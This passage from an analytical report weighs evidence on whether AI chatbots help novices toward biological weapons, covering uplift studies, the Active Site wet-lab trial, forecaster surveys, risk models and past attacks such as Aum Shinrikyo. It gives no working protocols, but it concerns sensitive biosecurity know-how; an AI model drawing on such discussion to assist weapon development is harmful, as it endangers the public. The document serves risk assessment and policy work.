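The study measured scores on a sample of on-screen biology problems and did not connect those scores to success at anything else. The 4.16 therefore does not mean that four times as many people could make a weapon, or that the risk has quadrupled.

It also matters whether novices know when they are right. When participants said they were completely confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time and those without about 35%. Models improved people's judgement of their own answers, but even with a model, more than half of the answers they were completely confident in were wrong.

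Scale AI's publicity overreached in the opposite direction from RAND's. The company wrote that "Years of study in biology can, in some cases, be approximated in hours" with a language model. But the study mostly measured participants' answers, not what they had learned. On a test of general molecular biology, novices with models scored 25.3% while the best model scored 49.2% on its own, so the novices failed to draw out much of the models' knowledge.

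### How experts reacted to the 2026 transcripts

In April 2026 the New York Times published an investigation based on scientists' conversations with chatbots they were testing for danger. In the most quoted reaction, David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said that a chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", which he found chilling, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

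Both could be true, because Relman was not claiming that the facts were secret. He was struck that the chatbot offered things he had not asked for, which a search engine rarely does. But like the 2023 classroom exercise, the investigation did not test what a person with only the internet would have put together in the same time. Relman is also a biosecurity expert who could recognise a good answer, so his alarm is much stronger evidence about the quality of the answer than about what a novice could have done with it.

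The other reactions were more mixed than the headlines. La Nación's *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*, a Spanish version of the investigation, reported that most experts still thought a major biological catastrophe unlikely, but that dozens said AI was one of several technologies that had significantly raised the risk by enabling more people to do harm. LiFO's *Τα AI chatbots μπορούν να περιγράψουν πώς φτιάχνονται βιολογικά όπλα* reported that experts judged one set of answers inaccurate in places but still useful to someone with relevant knowledge. This fits the 2024 results, in which trained biologists appeared to gain more from GPT-4 than students did, although the students used a more restricted version.

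### Finding, combining, explaining and troubleshooting

Much of the confusion comes from treating "information" as one thing. A model might help someone find facts, combine them, understand them, or work out why something has gone wrong. The objection that the information is already online answers worries about some of these kinds of help better than others.

The reply is strongest on finding information. RAND's best-rated team got its biology from published papers, and OpenAI's participants located dangerous material faster than OpenAI had expected. In the longest virology task of the study by Scale AI and SecureBio, everybody received the key scientific paper at the start, and the benefit of having a model disappeared. The internet-only group scored 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. One explanation is that models help mainly by leading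 people to the right source, so they help less once people have it. If so, the reply works better for people who search well than for beginners, who may not know what to look for. The result is shaky, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

Combining facts is different, because each can be public without anyone having published them together. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who had co-written the report on the 2023 classroom exercise, told the Times that some chatbots' answers combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning. The objection that the information is already online doesn't answer this worry, because it applies only to the individual facts. There is little evidence, however, that models help people combine information. RAND's contest tested this directly by requiring plans to work both biologically and operationally,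 and chatbots did not help. OpenAI's study could hardly have detected such help, because OpenAI had, as a precaution, built each task around a different agent and process so that no participant could assemble the answers into a single plan. AI developers have since run their own planning trials with experts and newer models.

The reply is only half right about explaining. Textbooks, lectures and forums are online too, but none of them will answer a reader's specific question at that reader's level and at any hour. When *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* asked participants which kind of help had been most useful, 35% chose explanations of concepts, 25% chose finding information and only 12% chose detecting errors. But the help people found most useful may not be what raised their scores. Analysis of the written responses found no significant increase in participants explaining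 things for themselves, and 80.5% of those with models had asked for direct answers to key questions. Copying a correct answer helps someone without necessarily improving their understanding, so they may struggle when the next problem is different.

The argument that "it is already online" is weakest for troubleshooting. When an experiment goes wrong, the explanation may depend on details that nobody has posted, so a search engine can't find them. The Virology Capabilities Test was designed to measure troubleshooting, and o3 did much better on it than experts with internet access. The analysis of the novices' responses also linked models to more correction of major errors, by an estimated 37 percentage points. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range of about 6 to 67 points, and software did the classifying.

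Answering written troubleshooting questions is still different from troubleshooting in a lab. Each test question already describes the symptoms of a problem in the right vocabulary. A novice in a lab would have to notice and describe those symptoms before a model could help, and then carry out its advice by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that put 153 novices in that position.

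## Reading the laboratory trials with novices

Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, opened a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to the 153 novices from late June to late August 2025. They worked four hours a day, five days a week, for about 156 hours in all. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and about half studied a biological subject, so many knew some theory.

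The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, with the safety filters off. Before being assigned to a group, everyone took a four-hour course in using language models.

The five tasks used harmless materials to imitate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants first practised measuring very small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus, and the last task was measuring an amount of genetic material. Active Site told participants what to achieve but not how, so they had to find a method, learn the equipment, and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, but they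 couldn't ask anyone outside for advice by email, message or forum post.

Before the trial began, Active Site publicly registered its main outcome, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Registration stops researchers from choosing the most striking measure after seeing the data. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, paid for part of the work and had a seat on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

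### Four people against five

Four people with models completed the core tasks, and five people without them did:

4 ÷ 77 = 5.2%

5 ÷ 76 = 6.6%

The model group's success rate was therefore 0.79 times the other group's. A one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from models, gave a p-value of 0.759.

With numbers this small, one or two people can change the result. One more success in the model group would have made the two rates practically equal. If two more people had succeeded with models and two fewer without, the rates would have been 7.8% and 3.9%, and the headline would have been that AI doubles a novice's chances. Even that difference would not have been statistically significant. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 to reach the usual threshold for significance, a success rate about two and a half times the internet group's.

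In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of novices' success rates with and without models runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chances to a quarter or multiplying them by about two and a half. In percentage points, the interval runs from a loss of 9.9 to a gain of 6.9. The trial therefore gives good grounds for rejecting a gain of 10 or 20 points from mid-2025 models, but almost none for rejecting a doubling of a novice's chances.

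The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than Active Site expected. It had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, and about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the success rates it observed, it calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The stricter exact test it used for the final analysis would have only about a 25% chance of detecting a doubling. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take at least 250 people per group, more than three times as many as took part.

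### What the forecasters expected

While the trial was running, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the result: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a median forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish. That would have been about 21 people in the model group, but only four finished. The trial was easily large enough to show that this forecast was wrong.

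The virologists' median forecasts were the furthest from the results, at 30% for the internet group and 40% for the model group, against 8% and 16% from the superforecasters. Although laboratory specialists are prominent among the sceptics, these virologists overestimated what beginners could do without AI by more than any other forecasters. However, they expected the smallest relative benefit from models, which was closer to what happened. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups of forecasters are uncertain.

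Learning the result changed forecasters' views of the wider danger only slightly. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which models raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, they put the risk at 0.7%. Their estimates covered accidents as well as attacks, and they evidently thought that much of the risk did not depend on novices with chatbots.

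### Results on single tasks

More participants completed each individual task than completed all the core tasks, so the results for individual tasks depend less on one or two people.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) |
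| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) |
| Measuring genetic material | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. The closest to significance was in keeping cells alive (p = 0.059). The model group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. That is suggestive, but the researchers tested several tasks without tightening the significance threshold, so one significant result is not strong evidence.

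Five people in the internet group completed all three core tasks. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the others, multiplying the group's three success rates would predict about one person (1.2%). The difference arose partly because participants had to keep cells alive before they could attempt the virus task, but a few people also seem to have been good at all three. Participants who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed with the cells, while heavier chatbot use did not predict success. Differences between people may have mattered more than whether they had a chatbot.

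Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model assumes that the tasks have something in common, so that the result on one helps to estimate the effect on another, and it allows for differences in ability between participants. It estimated that language models multiply a novice's success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%, which leaves about one chance in seven that language models had no effect or made novices less successful.

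By coincidence, this interval and the one for the main outcome both end at 2.62. The main outcome, which was registered, was finishing all three core tasks, and its interval is calculated directly from the nine people who finished. The 1.42 is for a single typical task and comes from an analysis that the researchers devised after seeing the low completion rates. It is a sensible best guess about a modest benefit, but it would be a mistake to quote it as a finding that AI makes novices 42% better at laboratory work.

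The researchers also divided the tasks into smaller steps, and more people in the model group than in the comparison group reached 21 of the 22. Active Site's shorter public account gives 16 of 17. These counts are less impressive than they sound because the steps come in sequence. Anybody who reaches the fifth has passed the first four, so an early lead can persist through all the later steps. Still, the result is consistent with novices who had models starting sooner and getting further before they got stuck.

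### Ten people at Los Alamos

A smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. It recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, who had never worked in a wet lab. All ten had internet access, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. The task was a common three-day procedure that uses bacteria to make a harmless protein.

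On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the model group finished. After a second attempt, the totals were three and four. (The paper's text mentions only one extra success in the internet group, but its results table and final total both show two.) Laboratory analysis then confirmed the protein in samples from two people in the internet group and three in the model group.

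Three people in the o1 group succeeded, against one in the internet group. If o1 made no difference, chance would give the o1 group a lead at least that large about one time in four. With one success in the internet group, the result would have been significant only if all five people with o1 had succeeded. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was too small to test for significance, and they argue that such trials should aim to describe how people and AI work together.

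The descriptions of the sessions are the most useful part. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away with the o1 model, but users then complained that its answers were so long that reading them slowed the work.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also advise choosing a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, so that any benefit shows up clearly. In Active Site's trial, five successes in the model group would have been enough for significance if nobody in the internet group had succeeded. But if a task is too hard for most people even with AI, there are too few successes to compare, as happened in this trial.

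### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

Sceptics read the trial as confirmation that skill is the barrier. The novices had a working laboratory, eight weeks, and some of the best models available with their filters off, yet about 95% of them failed. Active Site had also made the job easier than a real project by supplying all the materials, simplifying some of the tasks and letting people do them separately. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because people learn handling by watching somebody do it. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that making a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. The article adds that working out why a delicate experiment failed is a skill that can't be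 learned from a textbook alone.

Some of the results don't fit this reading. Keeping cells alive takes sterile technique and a trained eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices with only the internet learned to do it. The planners had expected 58.5% of the internet group to succeed at joining the DNA pieces, but only 18% did. That task depends heavily on knowing which pieces and materials to choose, and a language model ought to be able to supply that kind of knowledge.

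The models often gave wrong answers. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the same newspaper that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A virologist might have noticed the errors, but a beginner had little to check the answers against. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without increasingly believed that they were missing out.

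In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis of the participants' transcripts for SecureBio and RAND, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. In their illustration, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA pieces and the wrong way to join them, and a 2026 model gets both right. They also chart a rise in the accuracy of models' advice between the two dates. SecureBio has argued elsewhere that people overrate the tacit-knowledge barrier, so it is not neutral, but the trial's own figures support its conclusion for the DNA task. The transcripts cannot show how many participants would have succeeded with correct advice, because nobody repeated the trial with better models.

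### What better models might change

The trial's results put a rough limit on how much better help with the DNA task could have raised the success rate. Nobody could complete the core tasks without producing the virus, and 14 people in the model group did that. If a better model had got all 14 through the DNA task and changed nothing else, the group's success rate would have risen from 5% to at most 18%. That is nearly three times the internet group's rate, a statistically significant difference, but still below the forecasters' 27%. The limit is not absolute, because a model that saved people weeks on the DNA might also have left them more time for the virus. But most of the group would still have failed at a physical step.

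Paper tests of newer models give mixed results. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), from the company Gamow Labs, gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide on the next experiment. The best agents, running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. They interpreted past experiments well, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge to choose correctly, but a novice could not give that hint. The decisions were probably harder than any the novices had to make, though, because they came from drug discovery and genomics research, where there is no standard procedure to follow. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026), which tested 100 routine tasks, also found improvement from one model to the next, but some failures persisted.

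Another reply to the sceptics, besides the argument that models have improved, is that the participants used the models poorly. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have commented on it. The evidence for this reply is weak, since people who used models more, or uploaded more images, did no better with the cells. It is still possible that skilled use would help but few participants achieved it.

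The time limit is a better objection. The trial lasted eight weeks, whereas someone with a serious purpose could work for a year. The novices with models were usually further along when the trial ended, but we don't know whether that lead would have turned into more completed projects. The internet group would have kept learning too, and in a longer trial a head start might have mattered less.

### How much to ask of a trial

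METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published the lessons that one of the trial's co-authors drew from it. He finds the result informative partly because it surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and partly because it gives later results a measured baseline. Before 2026, experts disagreed widely about what untrained people could do in a laboratory without AI. He also warns that a trial like this measures both the model's ability and the participants' skill in using it, so it could underestimate what a model offers once people have practised or somebody has built better tools around it.

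The trial addressed one danger, a novice who gains practical skills from AI, and nobody has yet published a comparable trial with experts. It also took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new leading models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for each model in between. As METR acknowledges, this makes sense only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it cannot do with open-weight models.

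The trial cost $1.9 million, in the same range as some of the written biology tests that developers already rely on, so cost is less of an obstacle than it might seem. Much of the expense is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is cheap, but recruiting the several hundred people needed to detect a doubling would be expensive.

After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the model group would complete the core tasks in a repeat trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If the internet group's rate stayed at 6.6%, a trial would need about 500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even the difference forecast for 2030.

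## Reasoning from capability trends to future risk

People who accept every number in the Active Site trial can still disagree about the danger. Some judge it by how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices, which the trial tested directly, finding little measurable effect. Others judge it by what novices will manage with the models of 2028, because each generation of models has beaten the last on biology tests. The trial provides only one data point for that forecast, and nobody has measured how the help novices get changes from one generation to the next.

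Whether to focus on current or future models depends on the decision. A company that can change a model's safeguards next month should care mostly about what the model does now. A government that wants DNA companies to check their orders needs years to pass and implement a law, so it has to guess at models that don't exist yet. The developer of an open-weight model also has to look ahead, because it can't recall the weights after release.

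People who argue from current evidence want more proof of future risk than a rise in AI capabilities. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues wanted a sound account of how AI would lead to harm and a robust way to test that account. They judged the studies of 2024 to be early, and often speculative or limited in method. These weaknesses are a fair reason to distrust both alarming and reassuring conclusions.

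### The trend argument, link by link

Spelled out, the argument from the trend has four steps:

1. Models' scores on biology tests are rising and will go on rising.
2. A model with a higher score gives people more useful help.
3. That help eases the step that stops most would-be attackers.
4. So more people become able to attack, and the risk rises.

The first step has the best support. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the feasibility of laboratory instructions that models wrote for work with dangerous pathogens. On a ten-point scale, the instructions for bacteria and viruses passed the threshold of five during 2025, and those for bacteria were close to nine by 2026. Scores that close to the maximum may soon level off even if the models keep improving. Continued improvement is still a forecast,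 but people who expected slow progress on biology tests have a poor record.

The second step is much weaker. Chan and colleagues note that the leading model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about twice the 22.1% scored by virologists working in their own areas, but still got more than half the questions wrong. They add that such a score does not establish that a model can complete an experiment from start to finish.

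Two panels of forecasters provide some evidence about how closely test scores track laboratory results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the first panel when a model would match a top team of virologists on the virology test. The median answer was after 2030, but a model did so by April 2025. Parry and colleagues found that the second panel expected 27% of novices with models to finish the core tasks in the Active Site trial, but 5% did. The forecasters underestimated how soon models would reach that score and overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory with their help. The panels were different people, which weakens the comparison, but the simplest explanation is that test scores and laboratory results are less closely connected than most of the forecasters supposed.

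Models' scores seem more closely connected to physical results when a machine does the handling. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a liquid-dispensing robot followed a language model's scripts and assembled DNA with the expected sequence. They also describe CRISPR-GPT, a system of AI agents that junior researchers used to carry out successful gene-editing experiments. These researchers had some training and a laboratory, unlike an untrained person working alone. If scores do lead to physical results, people who already work in laboratories will probably achieve them first.

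Measuring the trend would take a second trial with the same tasks, similar people and newer models. SecureBio's finding that 2026 models give better advice on the DNA task suggests that the trend is upward, though nobody has yet tested whether the better advice helps more novices finish the task. Nikki Teran of NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, considers studies of people doing real biological work "far more informative than standard benchmarks" and wants more of them. She reads the early results as showing that AI does not yet significantly help novices at the bench, and the two camps disagree about whether it will.

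The third step is about attackers, so no test of a model can establish it. If most would-be attackers give up for lack of interest, patience or materials, better advice will change little. Parry and colleagues' panel seemed to agree, since a hypothetical fivefold gain for novices only doubled its median estimate of the risk.

### Putting numbers on the trend

The most cited attempt to turn the argument into a probability is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if testers found, in early 2026, that AI had one of thirteen abilities. Most of the specialists had doctorates, and 59% claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory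 biology.

The median specialist put the annual risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if a model matched the top team of virologists. Several other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The institute then worked with SecureBio to check whether any model had already reached the virologists' level, and found that OpenAI's o3 had. Most participants had expected this to happen between 2030 and 2040. The institute thought that models had probably also met a second of its conditions, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

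The risk today may not be 1.5%, because the specialists were imagining a world in which AI had reached a level they thought was years away. They may have assumed much else about that world, such as models that were also good at guiding beginners. Another of their answers suggests this. When the institute asked them to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus, their median was 1.25%, slightly lower than for the written test. With 46 people, the difference between the two medians may be noise. But a large change in what people can physically do ought to raise the estimate more than a test score does, so it seems unlikely that they treated the score simply as a sign of help to novices.

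The second panel's forecast adds to the doubt. Parry and colleagues surveyed this panel after o3's result was public, and its median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's figure for a world without the ability. The second panel's question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, which should, if anything, have raised the estimate. Perhaps some of the second panel hadn't heard about o3, or had heard but did not think its test score multiplied the risk by five.

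By contrast, the panels' estimates for physical ability are nearly the same. The second panel put the risk at 1.3% if half the novices in a trial succeeded at the core laboratory tasks, and the first put it at 1.25% if half of non-experts succeeded in making a virus. Forecasters seem to have a fairly stable view of what hands-on success would mean, but not of how to interpret test scores.

The forecasters behind all these medians disagreed widely. In the second panel's first round, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. The 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately had a median of 0.18%, which fell to 0.10% once they knew the result.

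The specialists also thought that safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk that they attributed to AI. Their estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against users who try to get round the restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check both customers and orders. The institute's summary also includes a requirement that the most advanced models stay closed, which matters because the developer of an open-weight model can't enforce restrictions on someone else's copy.

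Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, sets out the links one at a time. Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, an institute that studies AI policy, considers only epidemics that individuals or very small groups start on purpose. His model multiplies rough estimates of how many people could make a virus and avoid being stopped, how many of those would try in a given year, and how often an attempt would start an epidemic:

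annual risk ≈ people able × share who try × chance that an attempt takes off

He considers a scenario in which a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of STEM graduates to make a virus, and AI also helps people write attack plans that specialists judge satisfactory. The number of people able to make a virus then rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual risk rises about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. The risk rises less because he assumes that people who gain the ability through AI are less inclined to try than trained laboratory biologists.

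Righetti's threshold is better than a test score because it is a physical result that a trial can test for. The AI models of mid-2025 did not reach it. Active Site's upper limit for the gain was 6.9 percentage points, though its tasks were harmless stand-ins and its participants had only eight weeks. Righetti's estimates of the other quantities are far less certain. His 90% range for the higher risk runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the median estimate from his eleven reviewers was 0.6%. He also points out that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions using similar risk models. Such models are mainly useful for helping people find which numbers they disagree about.

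### A bigger number that measures something else

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 AI experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. On average, the panel put the probability of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks between 2025 and 2030 at 21%, or 12% if governments and organisations made pragmatic efforts to prevent one.

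Neither figure is an estimate of biological risk. The category combines biological weapons with malware, autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons, among others. A catastrophe could be a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, and a cyberattack might cause such a loss without killing anyone. The experts also seem to have applied "catastrophe" broadly, since even with the preventive efforts they gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of causing one.

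Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The panel's expertise was mostly in AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists corporate risk staff, policymakers, academics and people from government AI safety institutes. The survey is good evidence that such people are worried about misuse, but its figures are not comparable with the 0.3% or the 1.5%.

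### An old result and a premature alarm

In April 2024 ITIF claimed that experts had reversed their views on AI and biological threats. It relied on the RAND study, OpenAI's study of GPT-4 and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, all of which had found little or no added risk from the language models of the time. The RAND sentence that ITIF quoted begins with the words "current generation". But ITIF wrote as though experts had settled the matter, saying that an early, brittle consensus had "solidified into a more nuanced understanding".

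ITIF was responding, among other warnings, to Amodei's 2023 testimony, which it summarised as a forecast for "the next few years". Evidence from 2023 chatbots could not show whether he would be right about 2025 or 2026. ITIF also gave little evidence that people had changed their minds. It describes only RAND as having reversed its earlier assessment, and mostly compares one group's warnings with another group's findings.

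ITIF's policy advice for 2024 was better supported. Those studies could not have justified a ban on open-weight models, and the case for ITIF's preferred biosecurity rules, which apply whatever technology an attacker uses, does not depend on how good chatbots become. But ITIF was wrong to treat results from one moment as a lasting conclusion, since twelve months later o3 had matched the virologists. o3's result did not prove the alarm of 2023 right either, as the novice trial later showed.

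The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy group, makes the opposite mistake in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). As evidence of the threat, it cites trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had an advanced model. It adds that the "gap closed across successive model generations in mere months", but does not say which gap. It presumably means the gap between beginners and experts, because a closing gap between people with and without AI would mean AI was helping less.

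Better plans are evidence only for the part of the trend argument's second step that is done on paper. The commission writes as if the remaining steps had already followed. The concern it raises next, about weak checks on DNA orders, is sound without that assumption.

Someone who believes in the trend can avoid this by committing to dates. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecaster's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives late 2025 as the median date by which AI could support novices in acquiring and using known biological weapons. It expects AI to help experts develop novel ones by late 2026, and novices by early 2028. The first date fell only a few months after the novice trial, so the forecast required rapid improvement over models that had shown no significant benefit in the laboratory. The dates let readers hold the forecaster to account, although "support" is too vague for anyone to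 say that the forecast has failed.

### How old is the evidence?

Studies usually carry the date of publication, but the date that matters is when developers released the models that the researchers tested.

| Result | Models tested | How testers got answers from them | Age of the models when someone relied on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND attack plans | Two chatbots from summer 2023 | Versions that refused some questions | About 9 months, for ITIF in April 2024 |
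| OpenAI written tasks | GPT-4, from March 2023 | Unrestricted version for experts, standard version for students | About 13 months, for ITIF in April 2024 |
| Active Site laboratory trial | Leading models of mid-2025 | Safety filters off, four hours of training | About 18 months, for a decision at the end of 2026 |

Elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance, also affects how a result compares with later ones. RAND's result partly reflects the safeguards of 2023, so plotting it beside a later result from a model with its filters off will show a steeper rise than the models' knowledge alone would produce. Chan and colleagues warn more generally against comparing uplift figures from different kinds of study, because written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work measure different things. A trend line through such results may reflect changes in testing more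 than changes in AI.

If a model from 2025 could help people with a task, a model from 2027 almost certainly can too, although its developer may have made it refuse. But a finding that a model could not help holds only until a better model comes out, unless the obstacle was one that no model could remove. The trial could therefore remain a good guide for years if the novices failed because they lacked manual skill, but it may already be out of date if they failed because of bad advice.

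Forecasts also go out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's first panel gave 0.3% as the risk before AI reached certain abilities, but *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reported that AI had already reached one of them. Anyone who cites 0.3% as today's risk is using an estimate that no longer applied when it was published.

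## Drawing lessons from past biological attacks

Forecasts about AI-assisted attacks are guesses about people who have not attacked yet, so sceptics prefer to study past attackers. Steph Batalis, a researcher at CSET, told Transformer that history contains "less than a couple dozen" biological attacks. Sceptics argue that past attackers usually had enough information and failed for other reasons, so AI that supplied information would have changed little. The argument depends on whether each attacker was limited by missing knowledge, poor laboratory skill, bad organisation, their own aims, or the police.

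### Two sects and a government scientist

In 1984 members of an Oregon commune who followed the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh gave about 750 local people Salmonella poisoning, hoping to influence an election. Nobody died. The bacterium is a common cause of food poisoning, and the plotters had all the knowledge and skill their plan required. They did limited harm because they wanted only to make voters too ill to vote. Officials took about a year to establish that the outbreak was deliberate.

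Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese sect, wanted to kill on a large scale. According to Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, it had about $1 billion and a staff that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* reports that the sect opened its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and sprayed a bacterial toxin around government buildings and American bases. The toxin was harmless and nobody noticed. In 1993 the sect released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Residents complained about the smell and some pets and birds died, but no people were hurt.

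Olvera blames Aum's failure on inexperience. The sect started with a strain that was not dangerous, prepared it badly and could not spray it properly. She argues that each step might have looked correct on paper, but the sect's specialists had never done these particular jobs. This explanation is more convincing for the preparation than for the strain, because relying on a harmless strain looks like a gap in knowledge that a good adviser might have filled. One of her readers, who had worked with DNA, called Aum a case of "freakish incompetence" that others might not repeat, and thought the Oregon poisoners were more methodical.

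The sect had much more success with chemical weapons. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) reports 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injuries, while Transformer gives 14 deaths. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study of the sect for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. At its launch, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas with chemical weapons a trained person can "follow the recipe". This comparison is the best historical evidence the sceptics have, because the same organisation, with the same money and intentions, killed people with chemical weapons but nobody with biological ones.

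Even the sarin attack killed fewer people than it might have. David Manheim, founder of a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that the sect had not worked out where and how to release the chemical. The article suggests that today's language models might have helped with that planning. Biological weapons need such planning too, so Aum's story is not evidence that better information would have been useless at every stage.

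Aum Shinrikyo has an outsized influence on assessments of bioterrorism because there are few other cases to analyse, as NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* points out. The evidence about the sect is unusually good because *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on insiders' accounts. Bleek's *CNS Issue Brief* concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade the sect. A group that keeps trying would benefit from anything that helped it diagnose its failures.

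In 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a government scientist who worked on anthrax in a secure laboratory. He died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the knowledge, skill and material he needed, and AI would have helped him little. The attacker may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible, since the first letters told recipients to take penicillin. The case supports the biosecurity experts who worry more about a trained insider than about a novice.

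### Why Soviet scientists could not work from instructions

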